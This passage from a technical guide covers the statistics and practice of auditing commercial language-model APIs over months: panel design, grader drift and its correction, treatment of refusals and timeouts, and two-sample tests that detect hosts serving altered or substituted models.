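Using new questions in every wave avoids these problems but makes it hard to tell a change in the system from a change in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one candidate scores 50 per cent on this year's exam and another scored 60 per cent on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier.

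A mixed panel keeps some questions, called anchors, and replaces the others. Suppose the system scores 70 per cent on both groups in March. In April it scores 66 per cent on the anchors and 75 per cent on a new set of rotating questions. Its anchor score fell by 4 points, so the new questions must be about 9 points easier for this system than the ones they replaced. The auditor can subtract 9 points from later scores on the new set to continue the old series.

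That correction assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same number of points at every level of performance, which may be wrong. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems on two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. On a logarithmic scale, the differences between systems were about 21 per cent larger on the new version. The estimate is rough because there were only seven systems, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a distortion of 10 per cent would take about 31 systems.

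If nothing links the old and new versions of a measure, a series of scores can break unnoticed. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis rescaled its composite index at least five times without renaming it. For models scored both before and after a rescaling, the median ratio between the two scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88.

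Anchors can become easier or harder. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes the 10% of anchors that deviate most from the common trend, recalculates the link, and repeats this up to five times. This makes sense in an exam, where a question whose difficulty departs from the trend has probably leaked. In an audit, it could remove the evidence the auditor is looking for, because an update may change only some answers. Dropping an anchor is safer when the reason is unrelated to its scores, such as a change in the correct answer.

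Another safeguard is a common test-taker, which *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes as an alternative to common questions. The auditor can put every old and new question to an open-weight model that runs on the auditor's computer and never changes. Its scores roughly indicate whether the new questions are harder. If its scores on the anchor questions change by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the auditor's setup or scoring.

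### How noisy is an estimated change?

Let each wave contain m questions, each asked r times. The noise in an estimated change depends on three variances:

- b, the variance between questions, which is large if some are much harder than others;
- w, the variance within a question, meaning how much repeated answers to it differ;
- d, the variance in how much each question's score changes between waves.

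The average of r answers to one question has a variance of w/r around its true value. If the auditor draws new questions for each wave, the true values vary as well, so the average over m questions has a variance of (b + w/r)/m. The estimated change is the difference between two such averages. They are independent, so their variances add up:

Variance with new questions = 2(b/m + w/mr)

With a fixed panel, the auditor can subtract the old score from the new one question by question. A hard question is hard in both waves, so b cancels out. Each question still has its own deviation from the average change, with variance d, and answer noise from both waves, with variance 2w/r. Averaging over m questions gives:

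Variance with the same questions = d/m + 2w/mr

This is the formula that Miller uses to compare two models, applied to one system at two dates.

Suppose an audit asks 200 questions five times each, with b = 0.12 and w = 0.10, values that fit a yes-or-no score averaging about 67 per cent. If an update changes the score on every question equally, d = 0. The variance is then 2(0.12/200 + 0.10/1,000) = 0.0014 with new questions and 0.0002 with the same questions. The standard errors are the square roots, about 3.7 and 1.4 percentage points. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 10.5 points with new questions and 4 points with the same ones. An auditor using new questions would need seven times as many to be equally precise.

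The same 1,000 answers could instead come from 1,000 questions asked once each.

| Panel | New questions each wave | Same questions, d = 0 | Same questions, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 5 answers each | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 answer each | 2.1 points | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |

More questions help a lot when the panel is new each time, because repeats don't reduce b. With a fixed panel and d = 0, more questions make no difference. In practice d is above zero. The value of 0.05 is a cautious guess based on Wang's results for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. When Wang compared different models on it, the choice of questions usually contributed less than half as much to the standard error as randomness in the answers. With w = 0.10, this puts d below 0.05, and two versions of one system should differ less than two separate models.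 The d term disappears if the auditor makes claims only about the questions in the panel.

Measurements on real tests also favour fixed panels. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an auditor who compares only average scores can tell two models apart if they differ by at least 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. These comparisons require the auditor to keep the score of every answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, asked successive versions of open models the same 200 questions from each of five tests but kept only the totals, so they could not compare the versions question by question.

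These standard errors are for the whole panel. If the 200 questions are split equally among ten topics, each topic has only 20, and the standard error for a single topic is 4.5 points instead of 1.4, even with d = 0.

Some repeats are necessary even in a large panel, because one answer per question does not show how much the answers vary by chance. Kaplan samples the same model twice and checks that the difference is close to zero. Repeating only part of the panel takes fewer queries. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) took one answer to each of 880 programming tasks and a second answer to 220 of them. Across 16 model configurations, the resulting confidence intervals were a median of 30.6 per cent narrower than those from a random sample of 1,100 answers. They estimated a single score, not a change, but the same design would give an auditor a running check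 on w.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeating questions, unless the auditor wants to study the system at that setting. Cen and colleagues used temperature 0 for most of their models. At that setting, an auditor will probably miss an update that lowers the probability of the correct answer from 90 to 60 per cent, because the correct answer is still the most likely one.

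### When to send the questions

A system may behave differently at busy hours. Server load can alter individual answers, as Thinking Machines showed, and a provider might also save computing power when demand is high. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such rhythms in one snapshot of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they asked it the same physics question ten times every three hours. They chose a question that the model got right only some of the time. The 6,930 answers showed no overall trend, but a frequency analysis found six significant rhythms, which they interpret as a daily cycle that varies over the week. Together, the rhythms accounted for 20 per cent of the variance between time points and moved the score by about 14 points from peak to trough.

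These figures probably overstate the effect. The analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so about four would have appeared significant by chance. A large rhythm also seems unlikely because the average scores varied little more than they would have if the time made no difference. Scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have had one of about 0.082 by chance alone, and the published results imply an actual value of about 0.083. A smaller rhythm is still possible. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which repeated one task with GPT-4.1 over five days, found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable average scores.

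Protecting an audit against time effects takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the evidence for those effects is weak. If one wave runs on a Monday afternoon and the next on a Sunday night, any effect of load will look like a change in the system. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading queries evenly over one or more full weeks. An auditor can divide the week into blocks of a few hours and send a random part of the panel at a random moment in each block. Costa notes that question order and conversation history can both affect answers, so the order should also be random and each question should start a fresh conversation.

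The interval between waves determines how likely an audit is to overlap with a short fault. If a fault lasts L days and starts at a random time, and a short wave takes place every T days, the chance that they overlap is L/T, or 1 if L is longer than T. A two-day fault therefore has a 2 in 7 (about 29 per cent) chance of overlapping with a weekly wave, however many questions the wave contains. DeepSeek's V3.1-Terminus, which ran under the name deepseek-chat for seven days in September 2025, would have overlapped with a weekly wave but had less than a one in four chance of overlapping with a monthly one.

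A lasting change will still be present at the next weekly wave, on average 3.5 days after it begins, but that wave may not detect it. If each wave independently has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the average delay before detection is 3.5 + 7 × (1/0.8 − 1), or about 5 days. If the chance is 50 per cent, the average delay is 10.5 days.

### How to divide a budget

The number of queries is the product of the numbers of systems, questions, versions of each question, repeats and waves, so doubling any of them doubles the total. The table shows what an auditor can do with 1,000 answers a week and a fixed panel, when w = 0.10 and d = 0.

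| Plan | Smallest change with an 80 per cent chance of detection between two waves | Chance that a two-day fault meets a wave |
|---|---|---|
| One system, 200 questions 5 times, weekly | 4 points | 29% |
| One system, 1,000 questions once, weekly | 4 points | 29% |
| One system, 500 questions once, twice a week | 5.6 points | 57% |
| One system, 143 questions once, daily | 10.5 points | 100% |
| Two systems, 500 questions once each, weekly | 5.6 points | 29% |

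The auditor can make up for the imprecision of daily waves by combining several days. A good compromise is to split a panel of 1,000 questions into seven parts and send each part on its own fixed weekday. The auditor can then compare whole weeks as precisely as with one large weekly wave, and differences between weekdays cancel out. A two-day fault will affect about two parts, or 286 answers, and the auditor can detect it if it shifts scores by about 7 points. However, if the provider updates the system on a Thursday, that week's total mixes answers from before and after the update.

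Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. With Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was between 11 and 23 points, so a result of "no change" from a panel of this size doesn't rule out a smaller shift.

The best number of repeats depends on the cost of questions as well as answers. Someone has to write each question, check it and keep its scoring rule up to date. If this costs c per question and wave, and each answer costs a, a fixed panel gives the least noise for the money at

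r = √(2wc / da)

With w = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the best number of repeats per question is two if a question costs as much as an answer, and about six if it costs ten times as much. When answers are expensive, as with models that reason at length, it is better to use more questions and fewer repeats.

An auditor need not repeat every question the same number of times. If a system fails on a question once in a hundred times, five answers will include no failures 95 per cent of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore starts with a few answers to every question, uses them and features of the questions to predict which questions might fail after more attempts, and uses the remaining queries on those. An auditor who does this should keep the extra answers out of the regular series, because they would give more weight in the average to questions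 the auditor already suspected.

Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 on about 16 weeks of queries, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. To save money, they cut most answers off after 128 tokens and asked 145 of their 605 basic questions only once a week. Most of the budget went on the 21 additions to each election question. Without them, the same number of queries would have produced 22 plain answers to each question, enough to measure daily changes much more precisely but not to study how the models treat different users.

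## How are answers scored in the same way for months?

The precision of a fixed panel is useful only if the auditor scores March's answers and September's by the same standard. A provider may update the model that grades the answers, or a programmer may rewrite the code that extracts the final answer from a longer reply. A new version of the client software may alter the requests, and human raters may become stricter or leave. Any of these changes, known as instrument drift, can produce a trend in the scores even if the audited system has not changed.

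Changes in a scoring tool have already affected published comparisons. Perspective API, a free service developed at Google, rates how toxic a text is, and many researchers used it to grade language models. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used it to rescore old texts. In RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of about 100,000 prompts, the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. Many of the new scores were clearly better. For example, the score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

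But the new scores were not comparable with the old ones, and some rankings mixed the two. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, kept the score each model received when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues regraded the same stored text, the main toxicity score changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. HELM was only about six months old. Perspective's maintainers had warned that scores could change without an announcement.

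### Rules, classifiers, model judges and human raters

Auditors can grade answers with a fixed rule, a classifier trained for one task, a general language model (a "model judge") or people. The model judge price below is from *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) and is for grading requests of about 600 tokens. The human price is based on one minute per answer at $15 an hour.

| Grader | Cost of grading 1,000 answers | What may change during an audit |
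|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | Almost nothing | The extraction code, or the format of the system's answers |
| Classifier | Little or nothing | The model behind a hosted classifier |
| Model judge through an API | About $1.60 | The judge's version, system prompt or settings |
| Human raters | About $250 | The raters' strictness, their reading of the instructions, or the raters themselves |

An exact-match rule stays the same until the auditor edits it, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because the format is new. In the 2024 forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so low in mathematics on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The maintainers replied that the model had not introduced its results with the expected phrase, so even correct answers did not count. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that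 many models rose 200 places or more after the maintainers replaced the code that extracted answers. There is a similar dispute about format over a well-known 2023 study of changes in ChatGPT.

A classifier or open-weight judge on the auditor's own computer can stay the same for years, while one hosted by someone else can change or disappear. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for how researchers build measuring tools. An auditor who has used Perspective for years needs to grade a set of answers with both it and its replacement before that date, because Perspective won't be available afterwards.

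Model judges can apply much more complicated standards than rules can, but their strictness varies a lot between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade the same school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score changed between versions in all five pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. An older judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before it could grade the English essays.

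A newer version of a judge may be stricter or more lenient than the last, so an auditor cannot correct for updates by adding a few points each time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, whereas GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. Mistral Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each proposal but then gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. Scoring essays and proposals requires fine judgement. A judge that only decides whether a system refused a request may well be more stable, but the auditor would still have to check.

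Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that one small judge was right 46.3 per cent of the time with a single vote and 48.2 per cent with the majority of five.

Trained people can be much more consistent than model judges. On four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the average scores of two trained raters differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while those of 11 model judges spread over 15 to 33 per cent. A larger group naturally spreads more, but after adjusting for this, the model judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters. But people are expensive, and their standards can also drift over months.

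An auditor who only wants to know whether the answers have changed can compare the texts directly instead of grading them, as *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does.

### How a grader's errors turn into a trend

Two numbers describe how accurately a grader detects a bad behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it does not flag.

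Suppose 10 per cent of a system's answers are bad throughout an audit, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are bad, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless answers, so the measured rate of bad answers is 13.5 per cent. Then an update to the grader lowers its specificity to 90 per cent. It now wrongly flags 90 harmless answers, and the measured rate rises by a third, to 18 per cent, although the system has not changed.

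If the auditor knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered. With p for the measured rate, θ for the true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the measured rate is the sum of the correct and the false flags:

p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 before the update and (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 after it. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges.

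The correction works only if the auditor uses the current grader's error rates. An auditor who missed the update and kept using a specificity of 95 per cent would get a corrected rate of 15.3 per cent, which is still about one and a half times the true rate. The formula also fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the grader then flags bad and harmless answers equally often, so its flags carry no information.

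In practice the auditor estimates the error rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)θ²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − θ)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of answers in the audit, m the number of labelled bad answers and r the number of labelled harmless ones. In the example, with n = 1,000 and m = r = 100, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points before the grader's update, compared with 1.1 for the uncorrected rate. Three quarters of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity, so it would help most to label more harmless answers. If the auditor labels a separate set after the update, the standard error of the difference between the two corrected rates is about 4.6 points. That would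 wipe out most of the advantage of a fixed panel.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure this way. If only 1 per cent of answers are bad, the original grader flags 5.85 per cent, and about 85 per cent of its flags are false. The measured rate may by chance fall below the 5 per cent expected from false flags alone. The formula then gives a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a classifier with a specificity of 96.8 per cent and set negative estimates to zero. When behaviour is rare, it is better for people to read every flagged answer.

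The auditor must also assume that the grader's error rates do not depend on which system, or which version of it, wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's error rates to both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The same could happen in an audit if an update made a system's answers longer or more cautious and the grader graded them less accurately as a result. After a large change, the auditor should therefore have people label some of the new answers too.

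### Keeping the standard fixed

Grading the whole series with one grader is usually better than correcting the results of several. If the grader's error rates stay constant, the measured change is the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. With the original grader above, a real rise from 10 to 20 per cent would appear as a rise from 13.5 to 22 per cent. Constant errors make a real change look somewhat smaller, but they don't create a change where there was none. A mediocre grader that stays the same can therefore be more useful for following a trend than a good one that keeps changing.

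An auditor who keeps the raw answers can rescore the whole series with a new grader when the old one is no longer available. At Li's prices, using a model judge to rescore a year of answers, at 1,000 a week, would cost about $80. The auditor should rescore them in one short session and in random order, so that a change in the judge partway through doesn't look like a difference between periods. Each score needs its own date, because it may be much newer than the answer.

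Before replacing a grader, the auditor should run the old and new versions side by side on the same answers. Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 grading calls and depends on what has changed:

- If the new judge gives more than half the answers the same score, or barely separates good answers from bad ones, the auditor should not use it.
- If it ranks the answers differently, by more than repeated grading with one version would explain, the auditor should rescore the old answers.
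- If only the general level has moved, a correction may be enough.

The thresholds are conventions, and the correction can be incomplete. Based on the test, a correction was recommended for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but on a larger set of proposals it only reduced disagreements about which ones passed from 33 to 19 per cent.

A hosted judge can also change without the auditor planning it. The auditor can detect this by having the judge regrade a fixed set of stored answers in every wave. Since the answers don't change, any shift in their scores must come from the grading. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays would reliably reveal four of the five shifts between judges, but detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

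Yes-or-no scores need larger sets. If specificity drops from 95 to 90 per cent, a set of 100 harmless answers will contain about five new false flags. Even if no answer changes in the other direction, that is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.06). A set of 200 would contain about ten, which is clear evidence of a drop (p = 0.002).

Li tested this safeguard in simulations where a judge graded a stream of answers. With 200 human-labelled answers, and the judge regrading one of them after every five new answers, the monitor detected the judge's switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs on a set of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries. With 50 labelled answers and one regrading per twenty new answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each set. An artificial change that made the judge harsher was more dangerous. With 50 labelled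 chatbot answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores set off the product's alarm first.

Human raters need similar checks. The auditor can mix old and new answers in each batch and remove dates, model names and other clues to when the system wrote them. Otherwise, a rater who expects the system to get worse may grade recent answers more harshly. Some of the old answers should be ones the same people have rated before, so that the auditor can see whether their standards have changed.

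Regrading stored answers doesn't test the software that sends the questions. To test it, the auditor can use the same prompts, client and scoring code in every wave to question the local open-weight model that also helps compare old and new questions. If the grades of stored answers stay the same but the local model's new answers score differently, the fault is probably in the prompts, the client or the local setup. If both are steady and only the commercial system's scores change, the auditor's tools are a much less likely cause. The local model won't reveal a fault that affects only the connection to the provider.

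### Refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers

Some requests produce nothing that the grader can score. Calculating accuracy without them can skew the result, because the missing answers are rarely a random selection. In the example below, a provider adds a filter between two waves of 1,000 questions. The filter blocks many questions that the system used to get wrong and a few that it got right.

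| Outcome | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 680 |
| Wrong | 250 | 120 |
| Refused | 50 | 200 |
| Accuracy without refusals | 73.7% | 85.0% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 70.0% | 68.0% |

Leaving out refusals makes accuracy seem to rise by 11 points, although users now get fewer correct answers. Counting refusals as wrong would avoid this but would hide that the system makes half as many errors. The auditor should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

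Timeouts can create the same illusion. Hard questions often take longest to answer, so a slow server may time out mostly on those, and leaving them out would raise the average score. The auditor should retry failed requests according to a fixed rule and record every attempt. If some answers are still missing, the auditor can calculate the score twice, counting them all as wrong and then all as correct. With 30 of 1,000 answers missing, the two scores differ by 3 percentage points, and the missing answers alone could explain a smaller change.

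A length limit can make a change of style look like a loss of ability. Under a limit like Cen and colleagues' 128 tokens, a new model version that writes longer introductions may be cut off before it reaches a conclusion. The API normally reports when an answer hits the limit, so the auditor can count these cases separately.

Even a few unreadable replies can affect the result. Fan and colleagues could extract an answer from 98.6 per cent of replies on average, and left the rest out of their main analysis. The average change between successive versions of a model was 8.00 points in that analysis, and 8.93 when they counted the unreadable replies as wrong.

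Replacing an unreadable answer with a default is worse, because the default looks like a real observation. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of model judges debated which of two answers was better, and their accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But the software had recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and had not saved the raw replies, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

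## How can two batches of answers show that the model behind them differs?

Gao and colleagues compare answers without grading them, using a two-sample test called Model Equality Testing. One batch of answers comes from a reference distribution P, and the other from Q, the distribution of answers from the endpoint being tested. The null hypothesis is that P = Q over a chosen set of prompts, meaning that every possible answer to each prompt has the same probability under both. The auditor has to request the same temperature and length limit for both batches.

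The meaning of a rejection depends on the reference. If the auditor uses earlier answers from the same endpoint, a rejection shows that the endpoint has changed since then. This also works for closed models, but a host that has served a compressed model since the first day will pass every time.

An auditor who runs a model's published weights locally can detect from a single batch of a host's answers that the host's model deviates from them, but not when the deviation began. The auditor must format prompts as the host does. The standard template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but Gao and colleagues noticed that the token counts returned by the APIs matched an older template without it, so they used the older one. By October 2024 the host Together AI had switched to the dated template, so anyone who repeated the audit with the old reference would have compared answers to two different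 prompts.

For closed models sold through resellers, the auditor can use answers from the developer's own API as the reference. If those answers are months old, a rejection may mean that the developer has since changed the model and the reseller is correctly serving the new version.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

Long answers rarely repeat word for word, even when they come from the same model, so counting identical answers reveals little. The auditor needs a measure of how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues got the best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, so "a b c" and "a b d" score 2.

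The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the similarity within batches with the similarity between them:

MMD estimate = average similarity within batch one + average similarity within batch two − 2 × average similarity between the batches

The averages compare only answers to the same prompt, and never an answer with itself. If both batches come from the same distribution, answers from different batches should be about as similar as answers from the same batch, so the estimate should be close to zero.

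Suppose batch one contains "a b c" and "a b d", and batch two contains "a e c" and "f e c". The answers in batch one match at two positions, and so do those in batch two. The four pairs across the batches match at 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

To judge whether 2 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If P = Q, chance alone determined which answers ended up in which batch, so all three ways of splitting the four answers into two pairs were equally likely.

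| One batch | Other batch | MMD estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a b c, a b d | a e c, f e c | 2 |
| a b c, a e c | a b d, f e c | −1 |
| a b c, f e c | a b d, a e c | −1 |

The p-value is the share of splits with an estimate at least as large as the actual split's. Here the actual split has the largest estimate of the three, so the p-value is one in three, the lowest possible with four answers in total. Four answers per batch allow 35 splits and a p-value as low as 0.029. Ten per batch allow 92,378 splits, so a program usually tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them at random. If each prompt has a fixed number of answers, the program should shuffle the answers separately for each prompt.

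An auditor with local weights can instead draw many pairs of batches from the reference model and see how large the estimate gets by chance. Gao and colleagues mostly did this because the permutation test can be less powerful.

The Hamming kernel has a blind spot. If Pᵢ(v) is the probability that token v appears at position i in an answer from P, and Qᵢ(v) the same for Q, the true MMD for a prompt is

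MMD = Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

Comparing tokens one position at a time ignores how tokens at different positions depend on each other. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, both have a 50 per cent chance of "yes" at each position. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from this comparison is therefore zero, although the two models never give the same answer.

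Comparing answers position by position can also exaggerate trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of answers from Mistral 7B, which shifted every character by one place. The MMD test rejected equality in every trial, but in 21 per cent of trials after they restored the space.

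### What the test detected in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they made themselves. They asked five open models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per answer. They compared each model at full 32-bit precision with altered versions that stored the weights with fewer bits or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the text traceable. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent.

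The results behind that median differ greatly between models. The table gives the share of tests that indicated a difference, and includes one model, Gemma-2 9B, from an additional experiment.

| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
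| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test flagged the 8-bit version as different no more often than it flagged the unchanged model. It was also poor at detecting fp16, a 16-bit format. Missing fp16 matters less in practice, because 16-bit precision is common and Gao and colleagues accept it as a faithful way to serve a model.

Further training was easier to detect. After 42 training steps on programming code, the test detected the change in Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even though the prompts were still passages from Wikipedia. A panel can therefore detect an update that the provider made for a purpose unrelated to the panel's prompts. The test almost always detected when one model was replaced with another, except for closely related models such as Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, where it detected the change about 75 per cent of the time.

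Audits in summer 2024 compared answers from 31 endpoints, run by nine companies and serving four of Meta's Llama models, with answers generated from Meta's own weights. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Each audit cost less than $1. Answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. They also varied less than they should have, possibly because the temperature was lower than requested.

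Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the study was still collecting answers, and these results do not show what the other companies serve today. They do show that customers could not rely on disclosure, since only one of the five companies with flagged endpoints, Fireworks, had disclosed an optimisation that could alter answers. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the study, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code and data are public, so others can check the analysis.

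### Compressed models and partial substitution

To save money, a host might serve the advertised model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested methods for detecting such substitution. Most methods that need only text failed even when every answer came from a compressed model. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's answers from those of its 8-bit version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking models to identify themselves revealed at best their family and developer. Benchmark scores also barely differed, with Llama-3 70B scoring 78.2 per cent on MMLU at its original precision and 77.8 per cent in an 8-bit format.

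Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test detected the compressed versions of three small models less than 20 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues had reported 79 per cent for one of them, Llama-3 8B. The reason for the gap is unclear, though Cai and colleagues' use of the permutation test may explain part of it. The test worked better for two larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, its detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as its false alarm rate.

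This collapse follows from the formula for the MMD. If a host sends a share ρ of requests to another model, each probability moves that share of the way towards the other model's. The MMD adds up squared differences, so it shrinks to ρ² of its value under full substitution. At 20 per cent substitution, the MMD is 4 per cent of that value, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers to detect it.

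Logprobs are much more sensitive to compression, but the host has to return them and the auditor needs the original weights for comparison. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which can certify what code and weights a server is running. In their test, it reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, but providers would have to install it.

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs only one API answer per prompt, but the auditor must run the published weights locally and read the model's probabilities. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor generates 100 local answers. The local model ranks every possible next token from most to least probable, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The auditor then finds where the API answer's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the host serves the same model, these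 positions should be evenly spread over the whole range. If they cluster near one end, for example because the host's model picks improbable tokens too often, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues gave the rank test and the MMD test 100 API answers per trial and averaged each test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100 per cent. For 4-bit versions of Gemma-2 9B, the rank test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. For 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B, the rank test scored 0.59 and the MMD test 0.50. Neither scored above 0.16 for any 8-bit version. For Llama 3.2 3B served live by Nebius and Novita, both tests rejected equality in more than 94 per cent of trials. Hardware also had a small effect. When the researchers ran the same model on another type of graphics processor, the MMD test rejected equality in 14 per cent of trials and the rank test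 in 9 per cent, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

An auditor without access to weights or logprobs can compare features of the text one at a time, as Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) do in *You've Changed*. They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as word count, sentiment and the share of long words. For each feature they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two samples in the share of texts below any one value. One feature was perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for GPT-2, an older model, to predict. The share of texts below a given perplexity differed by up to 36.5 percentage points between text-davinci-003 and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

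Comparing individual features of the answers shows what changed, for instance that they became longer or more cheerful. Word count and sentiment separated the models well, but a readability score sometimes did not. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten features and a significance level of 0.05, each feature needs a p-value below 0.005.

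The method also needs far more text than the MMD test. With 22,000 texts per sample, Dima and colleagues could distinguish between mixtures with 1 per cent and 5 per cent of texts from the newer model, but not between mixtures with none and 1 per cent.

### Resellers and relays

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. From September to December 2025 they audited three popular ones, each with eight models. They needed only text, and used the official APIs as the reference.

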